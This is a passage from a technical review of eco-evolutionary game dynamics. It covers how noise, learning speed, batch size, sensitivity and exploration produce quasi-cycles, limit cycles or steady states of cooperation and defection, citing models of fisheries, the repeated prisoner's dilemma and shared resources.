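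Rare large fluctuations can make the approximation fail even well away from the threshold. *Stochastic Description of a Bistable Frustrated Unit* (2012) found that the expansion predicts quasi-cycles caused by small fluctuations around a stable state but misses those that begin with one unusually large fluctuation. In the fishery that Gong and Cao's result describes, a repelling cycle surrounds the stable mix, and an attracting cycle surrounds both. Noise alone could eventually carry such a fishery across the repelling cycle, and this could not be predicted from the Jacobian at the steady mix.

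The borderline between a steady state and sustained oscillation can become unrecognisable when one variable is much faster than the other, as with fast learning. *Effects of intrinsic fluctuations in a prototypical chemical oscillator* (2013) studied a reaction whose deterministic oscillation jumps abruptly from small to large as a parameter changes. With a finite number of molecules, both small and large oscillations occurred on either side of the jump, and some simulations showed no sign of the Hopf bifurcation.

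### When the population's own size is the environment

The same expansion works if the number of players varies. In *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) let every payoff fall as the population becomes denser, so crowding is the environmental feedback. Individuals are born and die one at a time. The expansion uses the carrying capacity Ω, the number of individuals the environment can support, in place of the population size.

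They derive equations for the averages, variances and covariance of the numbers of players using each strategy. If the equilibrium at which both strategies coexist is stable, the averages settle there and the variances settle at constant values proportional to Ω. The fluctuations therefore shrink as 1/√Ω relative to the size of the population.

In the simulated game, each player gets a payoff of −10 against its own type and 1 against the other, and the death rate is 0.1. At a carrying capacity of Ω = 10,000, the equilibrium has about 3,000 players of each type, and the theory implies a standard deviation of about 30. Over ten million steps, the numbers stayed around the equilibrium. In a further 500 simulations at each of several carrying capacities, the variance rose in proportion to Ω, as the theory predicts.

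These runs test the size of the noise but cannot test a quasi-cycle. With payoffs of 1 between different types, a small excess of one strategy leaves the growth of the other unchanged at the equilibrium, so disturbances fade without circling. (The printed equation for the covariance also doubles two terms that should appear once. Both are zero in the simulated game, so the simulations could not reveal the error.)

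Wang, Li and Liu conclude that noise does not disrupt the stability of such games when Ω is large. This is true in the sense that the population stays near its equilibrium, but it can keep oscillating indefinitely even when its variance is constant, as in the worked example at ε = 0.1. The theory also assumes a stable equilibrium, so it does not apply to populations below ε_c.

### Noise in the payoffs

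Demographic noise, such as one skipper happening to copy another, affects players separately and largely averages out in a big population. Payoff noise does not average out, however large the population, because an event such as a storm that halves everyone's catch affects all players at once.

Wang, Su and colleagues, whose finite-population model came up earlier, studied payoff noise that is unbiased: bad draws are as likely as good ones. In each generation they add one random number to the game, multiplied by an amount that depends on the two strategies involved. One player reproduces, or serves as a model for others, with a probability proportional to its fitness, which grows exponentially with payoff. For large populations and weak selection, the noise leaves behind a systematic term in the replicator equation. With two strategies, the advantage of cooperating gains an addition of:

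(1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²

σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the payoffs of cooperators and defectors fluctuate. The term favours whichever strategy is rarer. A strategy's growth depends on its fitness relative to the average, and when a common strategy has a good year, the average rises with it. A rare strategy with a good year gains almost the full benefit. If both strategies fluctuate equally, nobody gains a relative advantage and the term vanishes.

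In one prisoner's dilemma, defection was certain when noise was low. With more noise, the outcome was either defection or coexistence, depending on the starting mix, and with still more noise, coexistence was certain. The noise did not produce cycles, because a system with only one changing quantity cannot sustain them.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win adds β to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts α. If α exceeds β, the population spirals away from an equal mix of the three strategies. Without noise, it approaches the edges of the state space, where one strategy after another nearly takes over. With payoff noise proportional to the average payoffs, the population instead settles into a stable limit cycle. Near the equal mix, the three strategies fluctuate almost equally, so the noise has little effect and the population still spirals outward. Near the edges, the noise favours the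 rare strategies and pushes the population back. The cycle lies between these two regions, and stronger noise makes it smaller.

Wang, Su and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, for α = 1.1 and β = 1, every population that starts with unequal shares of all three strategies ends up on this cycle if the noise is less than about 2.3 times the average payoffs, in units adjusted for the strength of selection. With more noise, some populations settle on mixtures of two strategies instead.

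This is a true limit cycle, not a quasi-cycle, because it appears in the deterministic equation left after averaging over the noise and does not shrink as the population grows. The cycle also depends on how people learn. Wang, Su and colleagues found that payoff noise has no effect on the dynamics under pairwise comparison, the kind of rule used in the worked example. Their model has no environment that responds to the players, and they describe combining payoff noise with such an environment as an open problem.

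### An intermediate amount of noise

More noise makes a quasi-cycle larger but, in the linear approximation, not more regular, because it changes only the height of the spectrum. Some nonlinear systems oscillate most regularly at an intermediate level of noise, an effect called coherence resonance. Chen, Wu and Guan (2025) report a version of it on a grid of 400 by 400 sites in *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*.

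Each site holds a cooperator, a defector or nobody. Players interact with their four nearest neighbours, and they die less often when they earn more and when the environment is good. Cooperators improve the environment and defectors degrade it, at a rate set by ε. Neighbours' offspring fill the empty sites. The noise comes from mutation, which gives an offspring the opposite strategy to its parent with probability μ.

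The environment is barren and the population sparse much of the time. At unpredictable moments, cooperators form tight clusters, the environment recovers and the population grows. Defectors then invade the clusters, and the environment and population collapse again. Chen and colleagues tested ε = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, averaging 30 runs for each point. At ε = 1 and 10, population and environmental quality both peaked at a mutation probability between 0.01 and 0.1.

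The share of cooperators among living players rose steadily with the mutation probability, rather than peaking at the intermediate level of noise. Purely random strategies would give a share of one half, so part of that rise may be weak evidence that cooperation is a successful strategy.

Chen and colleagues used two measures at ε = 1 to show that the upswings are most regular at intermediate noise. The degree of coherence, which is the height of the spectrum's peak divided by its relative width, was highest at an intermediate mutation probability. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the intervals between upswings divided by their average length, was lowest there.

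The effect of environmental speed appears to be the reverse of that in the worked example. At ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the population reached higher peaks over a wider range of mutation probabilities, because it could settle into a steady state of small cooperative clusters. A slow environment remains good for a while after defectors have invaded, which gives the surviving clusters time to recover ground, whereas a fast one collapses before they can. This does not refute the speed argument, because the model does not meet that argument's premises. The model's environment has no level to return to, and clusters on a grid protect cooperators in a way that random pairing cannot. The result does show that a slow environment can steady a population when neighbours matter. The resonance also occurs only in a narrow range of games. It appears when the cost of cooperating is about 0.3 of its benefit,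 and it gradually disappears as that ratio rises beyond 0.4.

### Telling a quasi-cycle from a limit cycle

A population can swing between cooperation and defection whether or not its steady mix is stable, so a record of the swings is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The difference matters for reducing the swings, because a quasi-cycle shrinks if the population grows or the noise weakens, while a limit cycle persists until the learning speed, the payoffs or the environment changes.

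The most direct way to tell whether random fluctuations or an unstable mix cause the oscillations is to change the number of players. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, where the mix is stable, the typical swing in the share of cooperators falls from 6.3 percentage points to 0.63 when the population grows from 1,000 to 100,000. At ε = 0.063, where the mix is unstable, the share swings by about 20 percentage points either way, however large the population is. This test suits simulations and laboratory experiments. A real fishery can't be rerun with a hundred times as many boats, and comparing fisheries of different sizes works only if their payoffs and speeds are alike.

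The distribution of values in a single record can be used to tell a quasi-cycle from a regular wave. A quasi-cycle well above the threshold gives a bell curve, because the population is most often near the steady mix. A regular wave spends the most time near its turning points, so its values cluster at both ends of the range. Excess kurtosis measures this difference. It is 0 for a bell curve, −1.5 for a pure sine wave, and would be about −1.9 for a fast-learning cycle that jumps between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection.

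Wang and Turitsyn (2015), in *Data-Driven Diagnostics of Mechanism and Source of Sustained Oscillations*, tried this on simulated oscillations like those in electrical grids. They ran each mechanism 100 times and computed intervals containing 90% of the results:

| Mechanism | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Damped oscillation kept going by noise | −0.68 to 0.56 |
| Limit cycle with noise | −1.29 to −0.88 |
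| Damped oscillation driven by a regular outside force | −1.45 to −1.43 |

The intervals do not overlap, but each run contained about 75 rounds. Observing that many rounds in the pollution example above, which has a period of 22 years, would take more than 1,600 years. Estimates from only two or three rounds would vary far more widely.

The test also works less well close to the threshold. For 1,000 players in the worked example, the calculation with the curvature term gives an excess kurtosis of about −0.4 at ε = 0.07, −0.6 at the threshold and −0.8 at ε = 0.063. The change is gradual across ε_c, where the deterministic equations switch from a steady mix to a cycle, and a population of this size behaves much the same just above and just below it.

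Wang and Turitsyn found that noisy limit cycles and noise-driven damped oscillations both give a broad peak at similar frequencies, so the power spectrum does not clearly distinguish them. It is better at detecting the externally driven cycles described in the previous section, because a regular outside force produces a narrow spike. It can also show that a fluctuating quantity has no cycle. In the three-species model of *Noise seeded oscillators* (2026), two species can have quasi-cycles while the third fluctuates without a spectral peak.

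The two differ in the spectrum in how the width of the peak depends on population size. A quasi-cycle loses its rhythm at a rate set by the damping. In the worked example at ε = 0.1, the correlation between earlier and later states falls by 63% in about 58 units of time, or fewer than three rounds, whether there are 1,000 players or a million. A limit cycle keeps its rhythm longer in a larger population. *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise* (Boland, Galla and McKane, 2008) shows why with a model chemical reaction. When noise pushes the state sideways off the cycle, the dynamics pull it back. When noise pushes it forward or backward along the cycle, nothing corrects the error, so the timing drifts at random. With more molecules, the noise is weaker and the timing drifts more slowly, so the peak narrows toward a spike.

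Ecologists have used this difference to classify cycles in animal population records. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns* (2010) reports that Pineda-Krch and colleagues compared how long correlations last and classified wolverine population cycles as probable quasi-cycles. They classified the lynx and hare cycles in the Hudson's Bay Company's trapping records as most likely limit cycles.

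## Fast and slow adaptation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the models so far, a population changes a resource, and the resource changes which strategies do best. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no resource, but each player's environment still responds to what they do, because the other player is also learning. The two timescales are now how often the players play and how often they update their strategies. A player may watch hundreds of the other's choices before reconsidering, or change strategy after every one. As in the earlier models, frequent updating goes with swings between cooperation and defection, and infrequent updating with a steady state. The reason is mostly different, though, and concerns the quality of the information that fast learners act on.

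### Three strategies

Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, studied two players, Alice and Bob, who play one match of ten rounds after another. For each match, a player picks one of the three strategies from the previous section's repeated game: always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD) or tit-for-tat (TFT), which copies the other player's last move. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and TFT costs an extra 0.8 per match for the effort of remembering. The average payoffs per round are:

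| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| ALLD earns | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TFT earns | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

The 1.4, for example, comes from exploiting TFT's opening cooperation and then earning 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds.

ALLD is the only strategy that is the best reply to itself, so mutual ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, a state in which anyone who switches alone loses. But TFT earns only 0.17 less than ALLD against ALLD and 1.52 more against TFT, so it does better than ALLD once an opponent who otherwise plays ALLD chooses TFT about 10% of the time. Once TFT is common, ALLC earns 0.08 more than TFT because it avoids the cost of remembering. When an opponent who otherwise plays TFT chooses ALLC more than about 44% of the time, ALLD earns the most again. The payoffs therefore push players from ALLD to TFT to ALLC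 and back to ALLD.

### How Alice and Bob learn

Each player keeps a running score, called an attraction, for each of the three strategies. Alice watches Bob for B matches, where B is the batch size, and then updates all three scores at once:

new attraction = (1 − λ) × old attraction + average payoff the strategy would have earned against Bob's B choices

A strategy's score rises by what it would have earned, whether or not Alice used it. The parameter λ measures memory loss. At λ = 0 all past matches count equally, and at λ = 0.01 an observation from 100 updates ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

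The player then follows a logit rule, choosing strategy k with probability proportional to e^(βA_k), where A_k is the strategy's attraction and β is the player's sensitivity. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very large β the player almost always chooses the strategy with the highest attraction. At β = 0.1, a strategy whose attraction is 10 points higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

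If payoffs stayed constant, each attraction would settle at the payoff divided by λ. The long-run odds between two strategies therefore depend on β/λ times the difference in their payoffs. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, a strategy that earns 0.1 more per round than another ends up 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The rule assumes that Alice knows which strategy Bob used, but real players see only moves. Ten cooperative moves in a row look the same whether they come from ALLC or TFT. The difference matters to Alice because ALLD earns 5 against ALLC and 1.4 against TFT.

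### What perfect samples lead to

A player with a very large batch learns the other's mix of strategies exactly, and learning becomes deterministic. If the steps are also small, learning follows the replicator equation with an added term for memory loss. Without memory loss, both players end up playing ALLD, because the attractions of ALLC and TFT keep falling relative to that of ALLD until the players stop choosing them.

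Memory loss prevents this by limiting how far a strategy can fall behind. Suppose both players almost always defect. TFT then earns 0.17 less per round than ALLD, and at β/λ = 10 the odds of choosing TFT over ALLD settle at e^(−1.7), or about 0.18 to 1. The players would therefore choose TFT about 15% of the time. TFT starts to earn more than ALLD at 10%, so mutual defection would break down. At β/λ = 100 the odds would be about one in 24 million, and mutual defection would be stable.

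The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β. Solving Galla's equations for small steps gives two thresholds:

| λ/β | State near ALLD | Cooperative steady state |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.028 | stable | unstable |
| 0.028 to 0.035 | stable | stable |
| above 0.035 | does not exist | stable |

In part of the first range, Galla's simulations also show a cycle around the unstable cooperative state, though he warns that its exact shape is hard to compute. At λ/β = 0.1, both players choose TFT about 52% of the time, ALLC 31% and ALLD 16%, and earn about 2.5 per round, compared with 1 under mutual defection and 3 under full cooperation. This gain disappears when players forget much faster. At λ = 1, they remember only the last batch and choose almost at random unless they are very sensitive to payoffs.

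Galla had already found in 2009 that memory loss lowers the rate of defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without TFT. Defection always has the higher payoff in that game, and memory loss only keeps players from fully learning this. Part of the cooperation attributed to memory loss is therefore due to imperfect learning.

### What small samples lead to

With a batch of 10, Alice judges Bob from ten of his choices. If Bob plays ALLD 16% of the time, she will often see no ALLD and sometimes see it four times, and she responds to each sample as if it were his real mix. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the deterministic rule spirals into the cooperative steady state, but sampling errors keep the oscillation going. This is the noise-driven oscillation of the previous section, with batch size in place of population size. In Galla's simulations, the players' choices kept oscillating, while the average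 of 100 runs followed the deterministic path.

The linear noise approximation predicts how large the swings are:

| Batch size B | Typical swing in ALLD (mean 16%) | Typical swing in TFT (mean 52%) | Matches per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 230,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 23,000 |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 2,300 |
| 1 | 14 points | 11 points | 230 |

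The swings shrink as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, and a cycle takes about 230 updates for any B. Galla compared the predicted power spectrum with 1,000 simulated runs. They agreed very well for moderate and large batches and reasonably well at B = 10, but the theory failed at B = 1, where a typical swing of 14 percentage points around a mean of 16% is too large for a linear approximation. The swings near the critical speed in the previous section were also too large for one.

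Batch size B matters because it determines how much evidence each decision is based on. A player with memory loss λ effectively averages over the last B/λ matches, which is 1,000 matches when B = 10 and λ = 0.01. A player who updates after every match, but with β and λ ten times smaller, also averages over 1,000 matches, and their choices fluctuate by about the same amount. How noisy a learner is depends on how much each observed match changes their choices, and frequent updating is one way to increase that effect.

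When memory loss is very low, sampling noise can also change which strategy prevails. At β = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, players with large batches mostly defected. With small batches, TFT was the most common strategy, averaged over 400 runs of 100,000 time steps. Learners can therefore do better with poor samples than with perfect ones, even where the deterministic rule ends in mutual defection.

The cycles persisted when each player updated independently, with probability 1/B after any given match, so they do not depend on Alice and Bob updating at the same moment. They also appeared under experience-weighted attraction learning, a rule that economists fit to people's choices in laboratory games, with parameters roughly similar to the fitted ones. That rule can give less weight to payoffs a player missed than to payoffs received. The cycles persisted under a moderate reduction in the weight on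 missed payoffs but disappeared below some threshold. When missed payoffs counted for almost nothing, players could settle on a single strategy.

### The same game in a population

Before Galla's work on pairs, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found cycles among the same three strategies in finite populations with selection and mutation. The populations moved from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, with the payoffs favoring each change. The time average of these cycles can be entirely TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium. An infinitely large population with rare mutation evolves to ALLD instead.

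Bladon and colleagues used the same payoffs and varied the mutation rate. Under the standard equations for selection and mutation, the cooperative mix becomes stable when the probability of mutating to each other strategy exceeds about 0.0016, and the state near ALLD disappears at about 0.005. Increasing memory loss produces the same two changes in the same order, since both mutation and memory loss keep a losing strategy in use. Galla presents this parallel as one of his main results.

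Bladon and colleagues found the same pattern under four copying rules, although the thresholds moved. They also allowed players to make mistakes, which hurts TFT because two TFT players can get stuck retaliating in turn after a single error. They therefore added win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. Noise-driven cycles remained, now mainly between ALLD and win-stay, lose-shift. For some stretches, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy even though ALLD dominated the steady mix.

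*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) shows that mutation from just one of the three strategies (ALLC, ALLD and TFT) to another can produce limit cycles in a model without noise. Such cycles alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the players are few, poorly informed or prone to experiment.

### Whether "fast learning" means the same thing here

Cycles are less likely when Bob learns more slowly than Alice. A slow fish stock has the opposite effect on a fishing fleet, because it corrects the fleet's excesses later. If Bob's β and λ are both ten times smaller than Alice's, he learns ten times more slowly but would settle on the same mix. The cooperative steady state is then stable down to λ/β of about 0.015, compared with 0.028 when the two learn equally fast. A disturbance grows only by passing from Alice to Bob and back, so its growth depends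 on the geometric mean of their speeds. Forgetting damps it at a rate that depends on the arithmetic mean, which is larger whenever the speeds differ.

Forgetting plays the role that the environment's self-correction played in the earlier models. When both players drift from the steady state together, the disturbance grows at a rate of βk − λ. Here k measures self-reinforcement and equals 0.044 at λ/β = 0.1. This result is most similar to that of the resource model with exploration, where stability also depended on learning speed relative to the rate of random switching.

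This expression does not depend on the batch size, so updating more often, with smaller batches, cannot move the steady state or make it unstable. It only increases the noise, so it never moves the players across a threshold like ε_c.

Sensitivity is different, because it can produce cycles without any noise. Galla held λ/β at 0.1 and raised β. At small β the players spiral into the steady state. At larger β they overshoot, since each reacts strongly to a mix that the other is about to abandon, and the steady state gives way to a growing cycle. The eigenvalues put the change at β of about 1.4. In Galla's 2009 paper, rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and −1 has a threshold that can be written down exactly. The even mix is stable only if:

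λ > 1 − √(1 − β²/3)

For small β the right-hand side is about β²/6, so players who react twice as strongly need four times as much forgetting to settle. This is the nearest relative of the speed argument in the repeated game, since the cycle again comes from a correction that arrives late. Three changes that could each be called faster learning therefore have different effects:

| Change | Cooperative steady state | Oscillation |
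|---|---|---|
| Smaller batch | still stable | noise-driven; shrinks as 1/√B |
| Stronger reaction with the same memory loss | unstable once λ/β is below about 0.028 | cycle, or an end at ALLD |
| Stronger reaction and proportionally more memory loss | unstable above β ≈ 1.4, for λ/β = 0.1 | cycle caused by overshooting |

A later section takes up logit learning with a shared resource, where sensitivity and environmental speed act together.

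An experimenter could distinguish the first row from the others by asking people to watch more of their partner's choices before deciding. This would serve the same purpose as enlarging the population in the previous section.

### Learners with unequal speeds

So far, everyone in a population has learned at the same rate, but people learn differently, and that alone can affect how much they earn. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) studies matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Each player estimates the other's habits from past moves and shifts toward whatever would earn more, while a slow-moving average of their own earlier strategies holds them back. Without noise, both settle on an even mix and neither comes out ahead. With sampling noise, their strategies circle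 the even mix, and players who use different learning parameters can then earn unequal amounts over the long run.

In the prisoner's dilemma, unequal learning speeds can help everyone. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners, each of whom plays an endlessly repeated game with everyone. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. A strategy consists of reciprocity, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Both start at random and stay between 0.001 and 0.999. At every step, each learner changes both probabilities in the direction that most quickly raises its own payoff, by an amount proportional to its learning rate. Learners do not copy each other, and there is no noise.

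When all learners had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at always defecting (ALLD). When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Two players using this strategy each earn 0.499 per round, close to the maximum of 0.4995, while two defectors each earn 0.0005.

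Both outcomes follow from one rule. A partner's margin, r, is how much more likely they are to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises it by r through the partner's response, so cooperating more increases the payoff only when r exceeds one half. In a random starting population the average margin is zero, so everyone becomes less cooperative at first.

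Fast learners soon reach full defection, so by the time slow learners adjust, they are surrounded by defectors. Reciprocity then barely lowers their payoff, because it applies only after a partner has cooperated, which rarely happens. Against a population at ALLD, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Slow learners who started out highly reciprocal therefore lose their forgiveness but stay reciprocal, which makes them nearly TFT players. Their presence eventually makes cooperation advantageous for others, and cooperation recovers across the whole population.

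Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when everyone was switched to the same, sufficiently low rate. Switching a population from equal to varied rates did not prevent it from ending at ALLD. What happens before the collapse therefore determines the outcome. At the collapse, the equal-rate population has higher average reciprocity, but it lacks the few highly reciprocal learners on whom the recovery depends.

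Another 500 simulations with each kind of population tested whether cooperation survives a shock. Each run started with 250 learners at generous tit-for-tat and shifted the strategies of a random fraction of them, between 1% and 100%, by random amounts. All learners returned to full reciprocity in every run when learning rates varied, but none did in any run when the rates were equal. There is also a proof that a population with equal rates of at most 0.25 cannot recover if all its learners become slightly too forgiving by the same amount. In a simulation, an increase in forgiveness of one millionth sent such a population toward ALLD, while a population with varied rates went through damped oscillations and recovered.

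Generous tit-for-tat is so fragile because it gives every partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. Nothing therefore pushes a population playing it in any direction, or back to it after a small change. Convergence is also very slow. After 25,000 steps, one learner was still cooperating after only 68% of its partners' cooperative moves and exploiting the other learners' generosity. A smaller sample of the population, run for ten billion further updates at 100 times the learning rates, came close to generous tit-for-tat but did not reach it.

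The result held in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, though with 10 the outcome depended partly on chance. Greater variation in learning rates allowed cooperation at lower benefits, but below a certain benefit no amount of variation was enough to produce it.

These populations do not cycle as those of Imhof and colleagues do, because the learners here adjust two probabilities gradually and can stop at partial forgiveness. A population limited to ALLC, ALLD and TFT has to go from strict retaliation to unconditional cooperation, which defectors exploit. The critical speed ratio has no counterpart either, because two populations with the same average learning rate end in opposite states.

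Random noise can have some of the same effects as unequal learning speeds. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each update, a population with equal rates also reached something like generous tit-for-tat, but a single pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. Galla's pair avoids mutual defection because forgetting keeps all three strategies in use, while a pair that follows its payoff gradient has no way to restore reciprocity. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners know their exact payoffs against the whole population. It is still an open question what happens when each learner estimates its payoffs from a small sample of partners, as Alice and Bob do from a small batch of matches.

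## How the learning rule changes the result

Tilman and colleagues derived the critical speed ratio from the replicator equation, in which people copy others with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Real people may copy more abruptly, choose a strategy without copying anybody, or learn only from their own results. Under the copying and choice rules below, fast learning still produces cycles when the environment corrects itself. But how strongly people react to payoffs then matters as much as how often they reconsider, and some rules add damping that can steady the population.

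### Copying that is not proportional to the payoff gap

Liu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics*, let a player copy another with probability φ(β × payoff gap). The function φ can have any shape as long as it is smooth and always increases, and β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. The strategy equation becomes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[φ(βg) − φ(−βg)]

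For the S-shaped Fermi rule, the square bracket equals tanh(βg/2), which is close to βg/2 when the payoff gap g is small and approaches 1 when g is large. A player who would gain 8 by switching therefore switches hardly any faster than one who would gain 5.

In a fixed environment, the shape of φ affects only the pace, because the bracket always has the same sign as g. It also leaves the steady mix unchanged, since the bracket is zero exactly when g is zero. Near the mix, payoff gaps are small and the Fermi rule behaves like the replicator equation running β/2 times as fast. In a self-correcting environment, a population that reacts more strongly to payoffs can therefore cycle for the same reason as one that reconsiders more often. The critical speed ratio is multiplied by β/2, which raises it from 0.065 to about 0.33 at β = 10 in the worked example.

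Liu and colleagues used the environment of Weitz and colleagues, which has no self-correction. Changing the pace near the mix cannot change its stability there, so the condition for a stable mix is the same as with proportional copying. Far from the mix, however, the result differs. With proportional copying, an unstable mix always came with a heteroclinic cycle, whose stays near the extremes lengthened by the factor Δ_H·δ_L/(Δ_L·δ_H) each round. Under the Fermi rule, each incentive in that factor has to be replaced by its value after the tanh:

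tanh(βΔ_H/2) · tanh(βδ_L/2) / [tanh(βΔ_L/2) · tanh(βδ_H/2)]

The first row of the table below uses the payoffs of a game that Liu and colleagues simulated. The second row swaps the incentives to lead and to follow in each environment.

| Δ_L | Δ_H | δ_L | δ_H | Steady mix | Factor, proportional copying | Factor, Fermi rule with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | unstable | 1.33 | 0.67 |
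| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | stable | 0.75 | 1.49 |

In the first game, when copying is proportional, the incentive of 8 makes cooperators decline very quickly in a rich environment full of defectors. They become so rare that they take a long time to return. The Fermi rule caps the speed of that decline, so the population spends less time near the extremes and moves inward. The mixed equilibrium repels it, so it ends up on a limit cycle between that equilibrium and the extremes. This happens only if β, people's sensitivity to payoff differences, is above about 0.31. Below that, the Fermi rule is nearly proportional over the whole range of payoffs, and each cycle takes longer than the last, as it does with proportional copying.

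The second game has the reverse problem. A population that starts near the steady mix settles there, while one that starts far from it swings between the extremes in cycles that take longer and longer. An unstable limit cycle separates the two sets of starting points.

The Jacobian matrix cannot be used to detect either cycle because it contains only the slope of φ at a payoff gap of zero. Whether the extremes attract or repel depends on the values of φ at the four incentives, which may be large. Neither condition contains ε, so in this environment the result depends on sensitivity and payoffs, not on the speed of environmental change.

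Averages would not reveal the cycles either, because the average share of cooperators over a full limit cycle is exactly 1/(1 + θ), the same as at the steady mix. Liu and colleagues find that the average environment also matches its value at the steady mix, but this match can only be approximate, because g need not average zero when tanh(βg/2) does.

### Choosing a strategy without copying

Imitators can only adopt strategies that somebody is using. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, replaced imitation with the logit rule, which the learners Alice and Bob used in the repeated game. Every player reconsiders at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and cooperates with a probability that depends on the payoff advantage. The resource is again the one of Weitz and colleagues, but the strategy equation is now:

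dx/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−βg)) − x

Paarporn studied games in which a lone cooperator on a ruined resource loses (δ_H < 0) and cooperators restore the resource more slowly than defectors degrade it (θ < 1). Imitators always ruin the resource in these games, whatever the speed of learning. The simulated example has Δ_L = 0.5, Δ_H = 0.25, δ_L = 1.5, δ_H = −0.5, θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5. The resource recovers only if at least 55.6% of players cooperate, and the outcome changes three times as people become more sensitive to payoffs:

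| Sensitivity β | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.365 | the resource collapses, with 50% to 56% cooperators |
| 0.365 to 5.68 | steady mix with 55.6% cooperators |
| 5.68 to 7.84 | limit cycle, which widens as β rises |
| above 7.84 | the resource collapses, with about 3% cooperators |

The two collapses have different causes. Players who choose almost at random cooperate only about half the time, which is too little to maintain the resource. Highly sensitive players get trapped in defection, because on a ruined resource cooperating gives the higher payoff only when more than a quarter of the population cooperates. If everyone defects and β is 1, 38% of those who reconsider will cooperate anyway, which takes the population past that threshold. At β = 8 fewer than 2% do, which is too few to reach it. Moderately sensitive players therefore preserve a resource that both imitators and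 near-perfect optimisers would destroy.

Solving Paarporn's equations shows that the trap first appears at a β of about 7.2, before the cycle disappears at 7.84. Between these values, the population either cycles or collapses, depending on where it starts. Paarporn conjectures that the cycle ends when it has widened enough to touch the set of states that lead to collapse. He proves that the steady mix loses stability in a Hopf bifurcation at 5.68, but his evidence for the stability of the cycles and the final collapse comes from simulation.

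The effect of sensitivity becomes clearer near the steady mix, where the logit equation is approximately:

dx/dt ≈ x(1 − x)[βg − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first term is the replicator equation running β times as fast. The second pulls the population toward an even split, and its strength does not depend on β. A more sensitive population therefore responds faster to payoffs while the pull toward randomness stays the same. The trace shows the same balance:

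trace = βx(1 − x) ∂g/∂x − 1

The steady mix of strategies becomes unstable when self-reinforcement multiplied by β exceeds 1. This condition does not depend on the speed ratio, because this resource does not correct itself. A faster environment therefore cannot stabilise a population with β just above 5.68.

With a self-correcting environment, both sensitivity and speed count. For the pollutant and payoffs of the worked example, the trace becomes βx(1 − x)∂g/∂x − 1 − ε, where ε measures how fast the pollutant responds compared with how often people reconsider. The critical speed ratio then depends on β:

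| Sensitivity β | Critical speed ratio ε_c |
|---|---|
| below 14.3 | none: stable at every speed |
| 20 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.6 |

At β = 14.3, players choose a strategy with a payoff advantage of 0.1 about four times as often as the other. In this example, players must therefore be fairly sensitive to payoff differences for cycles to occur at any speed. Above that value of β, the speed argument holds in its original form. A logit population cannot remain at either extreme, because some players always choose the worse strategy, and there is only one steady mix. The population must therefore cycle if the environment is slower than ε_c.

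### Exploration as damping

The pull toward an even split is a form of exploration, because it comes from people choosing a strategy that currently has a lower payoff. *Cyclical behavior of evolutionary dynamics in coordination games with changing payoffs* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on how strong this exploration is. In its model, people always gain by doing what most others do, but a popular choice slowly becomes less attractive. When people choose the best reply, or follow the logit rule with little noise, preferences and behaviour approach closed orbits around the only steady state. When the noise is large, they approach the steady state itself. Under the replicator equation, which has no exploration, the population spirals outward without limit. Large noise corresponds to a small β, which makes the strategy term in the logit trace negative.

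*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in actor-critic learning, a standard type of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The learner has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much each action will earn in the long run, discounting future rewards by a factor γ per round. The actor holds the probabilities of choosing each action and shifts them toward actions with higher estimates. The critic learns much faster than the actor (100,000 times faster in one set of simulations), so its estimates are nearly correct for the players' current behaviour.

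With two actions, the learning can be written in terms of the log-odds of cooperating, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is now one player's probability of cooperating:

dz/dt = D − ηz

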